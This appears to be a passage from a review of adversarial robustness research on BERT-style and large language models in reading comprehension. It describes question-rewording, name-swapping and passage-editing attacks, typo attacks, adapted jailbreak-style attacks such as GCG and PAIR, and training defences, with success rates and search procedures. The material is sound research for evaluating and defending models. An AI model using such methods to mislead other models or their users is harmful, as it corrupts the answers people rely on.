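There are only 56 questions, so each is worth 1.8 EM points. BERT's exact answers fell from 46 to 32. This drop is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain by at least 11 points in either direction, and that margin assumes the questions are a random sample, which they are not.

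The result depended heavily on the model in a retest by Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, used both sets to evaluate a defence, with ordinary BERT models for comparison. On the 56 questions, BERT-base fell from 88.9 to 56.6 F1, but BERT-large only fell from 92.5 to 79.6. They warn that scores on such a small set fluctuate.

Gan and Ng don't give the size of their BERT, but it was probably BERT-large, because its EM on the full development set was 84.02, well above the 80.8 that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base. If so, two BERT-large models scored 63.2 and 79.6 F1 on the same 56 questions. The higher-scoring model, used by Xu and colleagues, was also better on the full development set, but only by about two points. The two studies agree closely on the 1,062 lightly reworded questions, where all three BERT models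 lost 2.3 to 3.2 F1 points.

The borrowed words may not explain the whole difference between a 25-point loss and a 4-point loss. The 56 questions were not harder to begin with, since BERT scored about the same on the original versions of both sets, but the sets differ in other ways. The hand-written questions change more of the original wording, and each has a passage with a tempting wrong answer. Gan and Ng also describe no independent check that these 56 questions kept their meaning.

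A better comparison would reword the same 56 questions just as heavily, but with words that don't appear in the passage. It would also help to know how often BERT chose the candidate answer next to the words borrowed for the question. Jia and Liang report the equivalent figure for AddSent, but Gan and Ng give only overall scores.

Judging whether two questions mean the same thing is also harder than it looks. Xu and colleagues illustrate oversensitivity with the question "What organization is the IPCC a part of?", which BERT answers correctly with "the United Nations". When the question is reworded as "What is the part of IPCC organization?", BERT answers "World Meteorological Organization". But the new question, as far as it makes sense, is about what belongs to the IPCC, not what the IPCC belongs to, so a different answer was to be expected. BERT's new answer is still wrong, since the World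 Meteorological Organization helped found the IPCC and is not a part of it.

### Changing what the question asks

In an undersensitivity attack, the attacker tries to change the question's meaning without changing the model's answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for altered questions that BERT answers with the same span but a higher probability. In one example, the passage says that Spanish soldiers attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT answers "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98 when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. The probability rises to 0.99 when the question is changed to "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?"

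The attack replaces either a named entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another, or a single word with another of the same part of speech. Welbl and colleagues collected the replacements from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, which gave them an average of 5,126 entities per type and 2,337 words per part of speech. They excluded parts of speech that tended to produce trivial or broken edits, including prepositions and determiners.

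The search needs only the model's probabilities. If ŷ is BERT's answer to the original question q about a passage t, the search looks for an altered question q′ that makes

Δ = P(ŷ | t, q′) − P(ŷ | t, q)

greater than zero. At each step it samples up to η random replacements, keeps the five altered questions with the highest Δ, and edits those again. It stops as soon as Δ is positive or after ρ steps.

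In an example with invented numbers, BERT gives "Prague" a probability of 0.80 as the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The example keeps two questions at each step instead of five.

| Step | Altered question | Probability of "Prague" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What city did Tesla move to in 1912? | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 1 | What city did Edison move to in 1880? | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 1 | What city did Marie Curie move to in 1880? | 0.60 | −0.20 |
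| 2 | What city did Edison move to in 1912? | 0.83 | +0.03 |

No single replacement succeeds. The search discards "Marie Curie", edits the other two questions again, and finds a combination that raises the probability. The person and the date in that question are both unrelated to the passage.

Requiring a higher probability excludes attacks where BERT repeats its answer with slightly less confidence, although BERT has still made the mistake. The requirement also accepts any increase, however small. In one published case, replacing "Fresno" with "Kilbride" raised the probability of the answer from 0.998 to 0.999. That result matters because BERT kept its answer when the city changed; the extra 0.001 means very little.

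### How often the search succeeds

Welbl and colleagues attacked BERT-large on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where it scored 73.0 EM and 76.5 F1, and BERT-base on NewsQA, which also includes unanswerable questions. They measured the share of questions for which the search found at least one successful variant, excluding questions that BERT had originally declined to answer.

The table gives the results for swapped names. The columns marked "new names" use a second set of entities that does not overlap with the first.

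| Candidates per step (η) | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, new names | NewsQA | NewsQA, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 44.0% | 40.7% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| 64 | 50.3% | 45.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% | 35.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.7% | 37.3% | 36.2% |

The top SQuAD figure, 54.7%, comes from a search of up to six steps, in which BERT may have to answer as many as 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 altered versions of each question. The figure is the share of questions for which at least one altered version went undetected, not the share of name changes that BERT ignores. Welbl and colleagues don't report how often a single random swap succeeds.

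The results suggest that BERT's attention to names varies a lot between questions. If every question were equally vulnerable and each new batch of candidates had an independent chance of success, doubling the candidates from 32 to 64 would raise the success rate from 44% to 69% (1 − 0.56²), and 256 candidates would raise it to 99%. The actual rate levels off at around 55%. Evidently, almost any change of name fails to mislead BERT on some questions, though some of these questions may contain no name to change.

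Swapping ordinary words works more often than swapping names. With one replacement and 32 candidates, it succeeded on more than 60% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with 34% for names, and a larger search raised the ordinary-word rate to 95%. On SQuAD 1.1, swapping names under the same limits succeeded on 70% of questions, twice the SQuAD 2.0 rate. The SQuAD 1.1 result is weaker evidence, though, because a model trained on that version can't decline to answer.

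### How many altered questions are valid

To estimate how many of the successful attacks were valid, Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 of each kind from the largest search.

| | Swapped names | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attack | 84% | 51% |
| Semantically incoherent | 5% | 24% |
| Syntax error | 6% | 10% |
| Same correct answer | 5% | 15% |

A typical valid attack changes "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" into a question about Tuvalu. One invalid attack replaces "annual" with "every year" in a question about carriage fees, so BERT is right to repeat its answer.

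Multiplying the success rates by these shares brings the two kinds of attack much closer together. The rate for names falls to about 46% of questions (84% of 54.7%), and the rate for ordinary words falls to about 48% (51% of 95%), if the 51% share holds at whatever budget produced the 95%. The real figures could be higher, because the search stops at its first success, and a question whose first successful variant is invalid may also have a valid one.

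The incoherent questions are still useful evidence. In one of them, "What year did the case go before the supreme court?" became "What scorer did the case go before the supreme court?", and BERT's original answer became more probable. The changed question has no correct answer, and BERT had been trained on SQuAD 2.0 to decline such questions. As Welbl and colleagues point out, this casts doubt on how much BERT used the replaced word.

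### Which questions are vulnerable

BERT gave its original answer a lower average probability on questions where an attack later succeeded (72.9%) than on those where attacks failed (83.8%). Welbl and colleagues treat this as a sign that undersensitivity goes together with poor comprehension, but some of the difference may come from their definition of success, which requires the probability to increase. A probability of 99% has much less room to increase than one of 60%.

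They also report that BERT's EM was 56.4 on the vulnerable questions and 73.0 on the whole dataset. This comparison is unfair because the whole dataset includes about 4,500 unanswerable questions that BERT correctly declined to answer, and the attack leaves those out. Their other figures imply that BERT's EM on the questions it tried to answer was between 57 and 69, so the vulnerable questions may be much harder than average or only slightly harder.

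The attack succeeded less often on "what" questions, which made up 56.4% of the questions that resisted it and 42.1% of those on which it succeeded. A "where" or "when" question asks for a place or a date, so BERT can often find a plausible answer by type without using much of the rest of the question. "What" usually narrows the type of answer less. Questions that name countries or cities were especially vulnerable, perhaps because such names have similar vectors and are hard for the model to tell apart.

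The weakness also seems to depend partly on the question and its passage. The attack succeeded against RoBERTa 34.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for BERT. On the questions where it succeeded against RoBERTa, it also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. However, only 17.5% of the specific altered questions found with RoBERTa also raised BERT's probability.

### Could one habit cause both failures?

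BERT's oversensitivity and undersensitivity to changes in the question could have the same cause. BERT may give a span a high score if the words around it resemble the question's words and the span is the right type of answer, without checking that the passage satisfies every part of the question.

The *Doctor Who* passage contains two years. Using words from the sentence about 1963 in the question raises that year's score, so the answer changes to 1963 even though the question's meaning has not changed. In the Fort Caroline passage, "renamed", "Spanish" and "attack" still point to San Mateo after "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces the fort in the question. His name matches nothing in the passage, so it doesn't raise any other candidate's score, and the answer stays the same. For a model that matches words this way, the outcome depends on whether the new words resemble something near another candidate,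 regardless of whether they change the question's meaning.

Xu and colleagues likewise blame a "simple pattern-match policy" for BERT's failures under rewording and added sentences. They use this explanation to motivate their defence but do not test it separately. Cao and colleagues' word-removal experiment is also consistent with it, since removing the names shared with the question hurt BERT's performance far less than removing the other content words.

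Welbl and colleagues found questions where swapping out a matching name raised the answer's probability. This is surprising if matching words raise an answer's score, but the probability can rise while the score falls, because a softmax depends on the gap between scores. Suppose the answer has a score of 5.0 and its only rival 3.0, which gives the answer a probability of 0.88. If swapping out a name lowers these scores to 4.5 and 2.0, the probability rises to 0.92. That could easily happen when the same name appears near both candidates. The search may also just be finding small accidental increases, since it has thousands of variants to choose from. Raw scores before and after each swap would help separate these explanations, but Welbl and colleagues report only probabilities.

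The thermodynamics example is a bigger problem. Neither "associated" nor "related" appears in the excerpt that Gan and Ng print, so the swap doesn't obviously bring the question closer to "nonconservative forces". Many of the 40 answers BERT lost under light rewording may be cases like this, where the model reacts to unfamiliar phrasing rather than to words near a competing answer.

Welbl and colleagues found an even stranger case by deliberately searching through existing SQuAD questions. Given a passage about the Normans, BERT answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at a probability of 0.78. It gave the same answer, at 0.84, when asked what type of proof system most commonly defines IP and AM, two terms from computer science. Matching words can't explain this, because the second question has almost nothing in common with the passage. BERT may have picked a phrase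 that looks like an answer whatever the question is. Such cases were rare, though.

The higher success rate of word swaps also appears to conflict with the idea that BERT relies on content words more than on names, but it is weak evidence either way. If BERT did rely more on content words, it should notice a changed noun more readily than a changed name. However, most questions contain more ordinary words than names, so the search has more places to try, and many of those words may have no match in the answer sentence. The manual check also found that barely half of the successful word swaps were valid.

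A direct test would measure both failures in one model, on the same questions. Gan and Ng used a BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1, while Welbl and colleagues mainly used one trained on SQuAD 2.0, so their results can't show whether the same questions are vulnerable to both. If the matching explanation is right, borrowed words should move the answer to the candidate they came from, and an equally heavy rewording without them should do much less harm. A changed name should go unnoticed mainly when the new name matches nothing near a rival. If BERT failed just as often in the opposite conditions, the two failures would probably need separate explanations, such as too little varied phrasing in its training questions and too few training examples where a name decides the answer.

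### Equivalent questions put to large language models

The 2026 study closest to Gan and Ng's is *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, by Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio. They gave ten large language models a question with a fixed text as evidence, then searched for a rewording with the same meaning that led the model to give an answer the text does not support. The models write their answers freely instead of copying a span from the text.

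Five of the models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, have public weights and 1 to 8 billion parameters. The other five, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are available only as a service. Sharma and colleagues used three datasets: ANAH-v2, which covers general topics; FailSafeQA, which has long financial filings; and FaithEval, which has passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge.

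The researchers adapted five existing attacks, most of which were originally designed to make models produce harmful text. Two of the attacks replace individual words, using BERT as the attacker's source of replacements. The success rate is the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful while the question still counted as equivalent. The table gives the range across all models and datasets.

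| Attack | Change to the question | Public models | Service-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Swaps words for synonyms | 0–10.7% | |
| GCG | Swaps words, guided by the model's gradients | 0–27.3% | |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites it, using feedback | 4.2–48.1% | 12.2–50.0% |
| SECA | A language model proposes rewordings, which a checker filters | 14.6–60.7% | 10.0–70.3% |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens at the end | 6.0–81.5% | |

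The two attacks that resemble span-level attacks on BERT are the weakest. Full rewordings succeed much more often, particularly on FaithEval, where the model has to follow a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. SECA succeeded 46.7% to 70.3% of the time against the five service-only models on FaithEval. On the other two datasets, it succeeded 10% to 25% of the time against four of those models and 40% to 51% against the fifth, MiniMax-M2.1.

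In a side experiment with GCG, the measured success rate depended heavily on the equivalence check. With loose limits on similarity, nearly every attack on two small models seemed to succeed, but the check rejected between 85% and 100% of the altered questions because their meaning had changed.

That check is done by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is also one of the ten models under attack. It decides whether two questions are equivalent and whether an answer is faithful. To see how reliable it is, Sharma and colleagues had two people label 150 randomly chosen examples. Of the questions that the judge accepted as equivalent, the two people accepted 81.5% and 89.3%. Of the answers that it marked as unfaithful, they also judged 75.0% and 86.8% unfaithful. It agreed with people about as well on Gemini's answers as on GPT-5-nano's, so it doesn't seem to favour its own answers.

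An attack succeeds only if both verdicts are right. If the errors are independent, a person would confirm only about 61% (0.815 × 0.750) or 78% (0.893 × 0.868) of the successes, depending on who checks. The judge also misses some real failures, which would offset part of this. But the people checked a random sample, while an attack keeps searching until the judge gives the required verdict, so it will tend to find the judge's mistakes. PAIR and SECA's service-only version even use the judge's unfaithfulness score to guide the search.

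Some of the published edits change the meaning of the question. One question asks for the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake in South Korea, and the altered version asks for the "leading theory". These differ because, according to the passage, experts first suspected one fault and later blamed another. Another edit changes the total number of shares to the total number "per share". In both cases the model responded that it was unable to answer, and the study counts this as a successful attack.

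Replies such as "Unable to answer" make up between a third and just over half of the successes against the public models, depending on the attack, and about 23% of those against the service-only models. Several of the attacks deliberately searched for questions that made those words more likely. Declining to answer a question that the text answers is a failure, but it is odd to call it a hallucination, since the model invents nothing.

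Other examples look much more like Gan and Ng's. In one, the passage describes a former granary in Duisburg whose construction in 1936 transformed concrete silo technology. The small Gemma model correctly answered that the building was a granary when asked for its "original purpose", but when asked for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it answered that the aim was to transform silo construction. The new wording is a fair paraphrase, and the wrong answer comes from a nearby sentence about the building's creation. This looks like the *Doctor Who* mistake, but a single case can't show that the same kind of matching caused it.

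The success rates are not comparable with BERT's scores because Gan and Ng gave BERT one fixed rewording of each question, while these attacks try many and keep the most harmful. An attack on BERT that searches for equivalent questions would be a fairer comparison, but neither Gan and Ng nor Welbl and colleagues ran one. The samples are also small. The table captions mention 100 examples, but every accuracy reported for the service-only models is a multiple of 0.02, which is what 50 examples would produce. With 50 examples, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

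Sharma and colleagues also tested only one of the two failures. They did not check whether a model repeats its answer when the meaning of a question changes, or compare borrowed words with other words. Their models are mostly small and fast, without extended reasoning, so their study does not show whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

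## What happens when people edit the passage

Software made nearly all the edits described so far. In *Human Adversarial QA* (2020), Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli had people edit SQuAD passages instead. The editors could change anything in a passage but not the question, and they could check after each change whether BERT still found the answer.

### Fifteen editors and ten passages

All 15 editors had taken a graduate course in deep learning or done some research in it. They each edited the same ten passages. Each passage came with one question, which BERT answered correctly before any editing. The editors had four minutes per passage and could run BERT as often as they liked. They had to make BERT miss the correct answer while keeping that answer somewhere in the passage.

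On average, 36.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 10% on the hardest passage to 64% on the easiest. Rahurkar and colleagues don't report how many attempts there were or how many different passages were successful, but they count how often each kind of edit succeeded.

| Edit | Successful uses |
|---|---|
| Splitting the answer sentence | 24 |
| Adding a distractor | 19 |
| Reordering sentences | 15 |
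| Rephrasing the answer sentence | 15 |
| Deleting sentences | 13 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 10 |
| Misspelling words | 6 |
| Adding a phrase such as "In reality" to the answer sentence | 6 |
| Merging the answer sentence with another | 4 |
| Making it unclear what a word refers to | 4 |
| Adding nonsense characters | 2 |

The counts add up to 118, but one passage could contain several kinds of edit, so there were probably fewer than 118 passages. The counts also depend on what the editors chose to try. For example, they tried rephrasing most often, but splitting succeeded more often. Without the number of attempts for each kind of edit, the counts don't show which works best.

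Splitting, reordering, deleting and merging make up 56 of the 118 uses. These edits mostly keep the passage's own words, so BERT's weakness is not limited to vocabulary. In one example, an editor split the sentence that answers how chloroplasts are similar to mitochondria and moved the two parts away from each other, and BERT gave a wrong answer.

One of the synonym edits is in the passage about Tesla's father that TASA also attacked. An editor changed "his father had originally wanted" to "his dad had actually envisioned", and BERT's answer changed even though the editor hadn't added a false copy of the sentence.

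Rahurkar and colleagues suggest that BERT may take its answer from whichever sentence best matches the question's words. This would explain why splitting works, since it can leave the answer in a sentence that shares fewer words with the question. It would also explain why reordering often had no effect, since moving a sentence doesn't change its words. It doesn't explain the 15 times reordering succeeded, although some of those passages also contained other edits.

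A human expert examined all the edited passages, and the team reports that the successful ones kept their meaning and the correct answer. The team does not mention a second reader or say whether the expert rejected any passages.

### Replacing passages with other Wikipedia versions

Unlike these editors, Wikipedia's editors are usually not trying to mislead BERT, so their changes are a better guide to what a model will meet in ordinary use. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took such changes from the revision histories of the articles behind SQuAD's development set.

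They compared each version of an article with the one before it and collected the paragraphs that had changed, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters. When the earlier version matched a SQuAD passage, they replaced the passage with the later version. If a passage matched several such pairs, they picked one at random.

To keep the answers valid, they required every gold answer to a question to appear in the new passage. For questions without an answer, they required the plausible wrong answers listed in SQuAD 2.0 to appear. This check only tests whether the words are present, so it would miss an edit that swapped "Gospić" and "Prague" in the sentence about Tesla's move.

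When people edited the passages, BERT-base-cased lost 0.21% of its F1 on SQuAD 1.1. This is a relative change, so a model with an F1 of 88 would lose about 0.2 points, compared with the 37 points BERT lost under TASA. All 16 encoder models in the study, BERT and its relatives, lost between 0.21% and 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1. The largest fall on either version of SQuAD was 3.06%, for the BERT variant ALBERT-xxlarge-v1 on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0.

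These small net losses include some larger changes in both directions. On SQuAD 2.0, Wu and colleagues found 384 cases where at least one model went from right to wrong, as well as edits that corrected a model's mistake. The kind of edit made little difference. Copy-editing and added detail were the most common kinds whether or not the models failed, and vandalism sometimes helped. The size of the edit was also almost uncorrelated with failure.

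The location of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the edit left the answer sentence unchanged in 34.5% of cases where a model went from right to wrong, compared with 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right. The odds of a failure were therefore nearly five times as high when the edit changed the answer sentence (65.5/34.5 divided by 28.5/71.5 is about 4.8). BERT does so well on average partly because many ordinary edits change some other sentence.

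Two people then answered the questions from a sample of 210 edited passages that had misled at least one model, and a third person settled disagreements. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of these cases.

### Large language models on the same edits

Large language models were about as stable on the full set of edits. Most lost less than 1.5%, though Falcon-7B lost 5.38% on SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues then searched the revision histories for the edits that most reduced the performance of the 16 encoder models.

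For each pair of versions, they tried both the earlier and the later one as the original. They kept the order that produced more failures across the 16 models and dropped every question that no model failed. This left 234 questions for SQuAD 1.1. No one had written these edits to mislead a model, so the difference between the two columns below comes from this selection. The encoder models and Flan-T5 are scored by F1, and the other models by whether the response contains a gold answer.

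| Model | All edits | Selected edits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large-cased | −0.63% | −16.05% |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.29% | −11.91% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.52% | −15.16% |
| Flan-T5-xl | −0.98% | −11.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.2% |

The first three models were bound to do badly as a group, because the questions were selected partly based on their failures. The last four were not used in the selection, so their lower scores suggest that they share some of the encoders' weaknesses.

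One of these edits expanded a list of University of Chicago alumni. The question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them, and the answer is Jon Corzine. The longer list also includes Jon Winkelreid, a former COO of Goldman Sachs who was CEO of a different company, so the Wikipedia editor had in effect added a distractor by accident. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both changed their answers to Winkelreid.

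However, some of the losses may come from invalid edits. GPT-4o fell from 93.16% to 85.9% on the 234 questions, a net loss of 17 answers. If 14% of the selected edits were invalid, as in the sample that people checked, about 33 questions would be affected, more than enough to account for GPT-4o's loss. That sample came from SQuAD 2.0 and a different selection, so the share of invalid edits here could be higher or lower.

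Wu and colleagues also tested 13 language models on seven other datasets, without selecting the harmful edits. The average loss was 3.89% on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and 4.71% on HotpotQA. It was 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people wrote to defeat particular models, including BERT. The largest loss, 22.24%, was on DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and arithmetic. They conclude that natural edits seriously impair this kind of reasoning. But correcting one figure in a passage can change the result of a calculation, and the check with human readers covered only SQuAD 2.0.

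In a later paper, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), the same team, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, studied how accuracy changes as a passage drifts from the version in a model's training data. They tested eight models with public training data on six datasets, and accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently fall with similarity.

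OLMo scored 12.5% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The test left out every question the model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers would score close to zero. The low score may therefore mean that OLMo was repeating the answers it gave without the passage. It also shows that an average over single revisions is a poor guide to performance on heavily edited passages.

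### Typing errors

Typos are ordinary edits too, and researchers can also choose them to harm a model's performance. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) asked whether typos do more damage in informative words than in other words. They put the typos in the question, not the passage.

Each word's importance was measured by its gradient, which is how strongly a small change to the word's vector would affect the model's error. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. Several typos were then tried in the chosen word, such as a missing letter, two swapped letters or a letter from a neighbouring key. The table gives BERT-base's scores on SQuAD 1.1 with one typo per question.

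| Word with the typo | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Largest gradient | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| Random | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Smallest gradient | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Errors in informative words do more damage, but even a typo in the least informative word lowered BERT's EM score by 38.6 points. In a sentiment test, where BERT only had to label a sentence positive or negative, a typo in the least informative word lowered its score by 1.2 points.

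One likely reason is that an extracted answer can change by a single word. F1 was 25.8 points above EM with the typo in the least informative word, compared with 7.8 points without a typo, so many of the new answers must have been partly right. Another reason is that BERT splits a misspelled word into different pieces. "Inspire" misspelled as "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with the original word.

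Sun and colleagues describe their typos as realistic, and a person could make each one, but their procedure tries a series of typos and stops when one changes the output. Even for the "random" row, they choose only the word at random, not the typo.

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) collected typos without any such search. Three people retyped 1,190 SQuAD questions without seeing what they were typing. BERT's EM fell from 72.77 to 69.16 and its F1 from 84.66 to 81.84. Only 51.6% of the retyped questions contained any change, so the loss on those was about 7 EM points (3.61/0.516). When software corrupted roughly a quarter of all words at random, EM fell by 11 points. That is about a quarter of the 44.8-point drop from one typo in Sun and colleagues' random row, although the two studies also differ in their questions and kinds of typo.

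### Average edits and worst edits

The Wikipedia and retyping tests measure the average effect of edits, while most attacks search for the most damaging edit, so the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose p is the share of all allowed edits to a question or its passage that would mislead the model. One edit picked at random succeeds with probability p. An attacker who tries n random edits succeeds with probability

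1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single edit has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent edits succeeds is about 63%. A search guided by the model's scores usually needs fewer tries.

The average failure rate also doesn't determine the worst case. A model that fails on 1% of the edits to every question has the same 1% average as a model that fails on every edit to 1% of the questions and never on the rest. An attacker with unlimited tries could mislead the first model on every question, but the second on only 1% of them. BERT seems to be between the two, since Welbl and colleagues' search for name changes levelled off at about 55% of questions.

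Cao and colleagues found that cutting passages down to the answer sentence raised BERT's average score. But when one of Rahurkar and colleagues' editors made the same cut to a single passage, BERT no longer answered correctly. Both results can be true, because a cut that helps on average can still hurt on some passages, and the editor needed only one of those.

Random single-word changes also lower accuracy much less than changes chosen by a search. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) misspelled one random word in each MNLI hypothesis, and BERT-large's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5%. BERT-ATTACK also changes about one word per hypothesis, but its search lowered BERT's accuracy to 7.9%, partly because some replacements changed the correct label.

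Searching for edits that make a model fail also tends to turn up invalid ones. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, paraphrased SQuAD passages by translating them into another language and back. Across all the paraphrases, RoBERTa-large's F1 fell by between 1.57% (through Spanish) and 20.13% (through Hindi). They then checked 247 paraphrases on which RoBERTa failed and judged only 53 to be fair tests that a person could still pass.

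They built a set of 158 questions from the failures, using GPT-3.5 to pick out the fair ones. BERT-large's F1 fell from 81.7 to 40.69 on this set, even though its mistakes had played no part in the selection. But in an earlier check, only 69% of the paraphrases that GPT-3.5 had approved were fair, so the set probably still contains many unfair questions.

The average is usually the more useful figure for someone running a question answering tool over an encyclopedia or a company's manuals, because the people who edit those texts aren't trying to mislead the model. The average estimates how many more mistakes their edits will cause, as long as it was measured on similar edits. But a small average may not be good enough where a single wrong answer could do serious harm, as in medicine.

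The worst case matters when the writer of a passage gains from a wrong answer, such as a seller whose product page the model reads. How close a real attacker can get to the worst case depends on their access to the model. Rahurkar and colleagues' editors needed no software, but they saw BERT's answer after every attempt. A seller who can't query the model has to guess which edits will work, or practise on a similar model.

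Chosen edits are also better than an average for studying how BERT matches a question to a passage, because many of the edits in an average never touch the answer sentence. A single valid failure shows that BERT doesn't always follow the meaning, but it doesn't show which words BERT relies on.

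## Whether training and reranking remove the weakness

Testing defences is another way to find out what BERT relies on. If training on one attack also protects BERT against different attacks, it has probably learned something general about matching a question to a passage. If it protects only against the attack used in training, BERT has more likely learned to recognise that attack's pattern.

### Training on one attack and testing on others

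In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on AddSentDiverse, then tested it against AddSent, AddAny and three new attacks, all of which add text to the passage. Wang and Bansal built AddSentDiverse in 2018 by adding about 22,000 AddSent-style examples to SQuAD.

AddAnyExtend runs AddAny's word search with a larger vocabulary that includes words from the passage. AddAnsCtx adds a copy of the answer sentence with the answer removed. AddNegAns adds a negated statement about a fake answer, similar to changing "I like this book" to "I do not like this movie".

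The table gives F1 scores. The last column is for a defence that Liu and colleagues designed themselves.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Trained on AddSentDiverse | Liu and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| AddAnyExtend | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.7 |
| AddAnsCtx | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| AddNegAns | 69.9 | 73.5 | 76.9 |

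Training on AddSentDiverse recovered about 79% of the F1 that BERT lost to AddSent and 91% of what it lost to AddAny, but only 18% to 24% of its losses to the other three attacks. The protection extended from grammatical sentences to AddAny's strings of words, but AddSent and AddAny both take many of their words from the question, so BERT may only have learned to disregard added text that resembles the question.

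Of these tests, AddAnsCtx most directly measures reliance on keyword matching, because the added sentence has all the keywords of the answer sentence but not the answer. Training on AddSentDiverse recovered only 2.5 of the 14 points BERT lost on AddAnsCtx.

Liu and colleagues' defence generates new attacks on the model during training. It inserts ten positions between two sentences of a passage and fills each with a weighted mixture of word vectors, much as T3's decoder does. It adjusts the weights until BERT selects an answer inside the inserted text, then keeps the highest-weighted word at each position. The defence then trains BERT on the resulting passages and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

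The defence varies the examples by randomly making the wording of the inserted text more or less similar to that of the question and the answer sentence. Without this step, average F1 across the five attacks fell from 73.0 to 69.7.

This defence protected BERT better than AddSentDiverse did against AddAnyExtend, whose meaningless strings resemble its own, but much less well against AddSent. Combining the two raised BERT to 81.7 on AddSent and 79.2 on both AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns. Each kind of training generally helped most against attacks that resembled its own examples.

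These scores may also overstate the protection, because the test passages stayed the same after BERT was retrained. AddAny's strings, for instance, came from searches against models older than BERT. An attacker could search again for text that misleads the retrained model. Since all five attacks add text, the results also don't show whether either kind of training helps when an attacker rewords the answer sentence.

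### Training on TASA's examples

TASA rewords the answer sentence and adds a false copy of it. Cao and colleagues replaced varying shares of SQuAD's training examples with TASA versions and trained BERT on each mixture. They report that with a suitable share, BERT resisted TASA better without losing much performance on unedited passages, and also improved on AddSent. They show the scores only in a chart.

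The improvement on AddSent may not come from the rewording. AddSent and TASA both add a sentence with a wrong answer to the end of the passage, and about 91% of the TASA passages made to mislead BERT contain one. If the training examples were similar, BERT could have improved on both attacks by learning to avoid answers in the last sentence.

Training on the reworded sentences alone would separate the two explanations. AddSent leaves the answer sentence unchanged, so if BERT improved on AddSent after that training, it would suggest that BERT had learned something about matching. Cao and colleagues did not report such a test.

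### Making BERT less sensitive to single words

Xu and colleagues used no examples from any attack, so their defence can't have worked by teaching BERT an attack's pattern. During training, it picks random words in the question and passage and replaces each word's vector with the average of its nearest neighbours' vectors. BERT processes both the original and the altered text. The defence then penalises differences between the two sets of vectors that self-attention produces:

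loss = answer loss + λ · average of ‖Cₗ − C′ₗ‖².

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Cₗ and C′ₗ are the self-attention outputs of layer l for the original and altered text, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the average covers a few randomly chosen layers.

The next table gives F1 before and after adding the defence. Both sets of reworded questions come from Gan and Ng. One is lightly reworded, and the other uses words taken from near a wrong answer.

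| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SQuAD | 87.3 → 88.5 | 93.3 → 91.8 |
| AddSent | 52.9 → 57.0 | 67.8 → 69.8 |
| AddOneSent | 63.4 → 67.1 | 76.5 → 76.9 |
| Lightly reworded questions | 85.3 → 86.3 | 91.0 → 91.5 |
| Questions with borrowed words | 56.6 → 60.8 | 79.6 → 80.9 |

BERT-base improved on all four attacks, by 4.1, 3.7, 1.0 and 4.2 points, but the gain on AddSent is only about 12% of what it had lost. It also improved by 1.2 points on unedited SQuAD, so some of the gains under attack may come from the model being better overall. BERT-large gained less under attack, and its score on unedited SQuAD fell.

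The 4.2-point gain is particularly uncertain because that set has only 56 questions. When the defence altered only the words of the question, BERT-base gained 8.9 points on the same set, but BERT-large lost 1.6.

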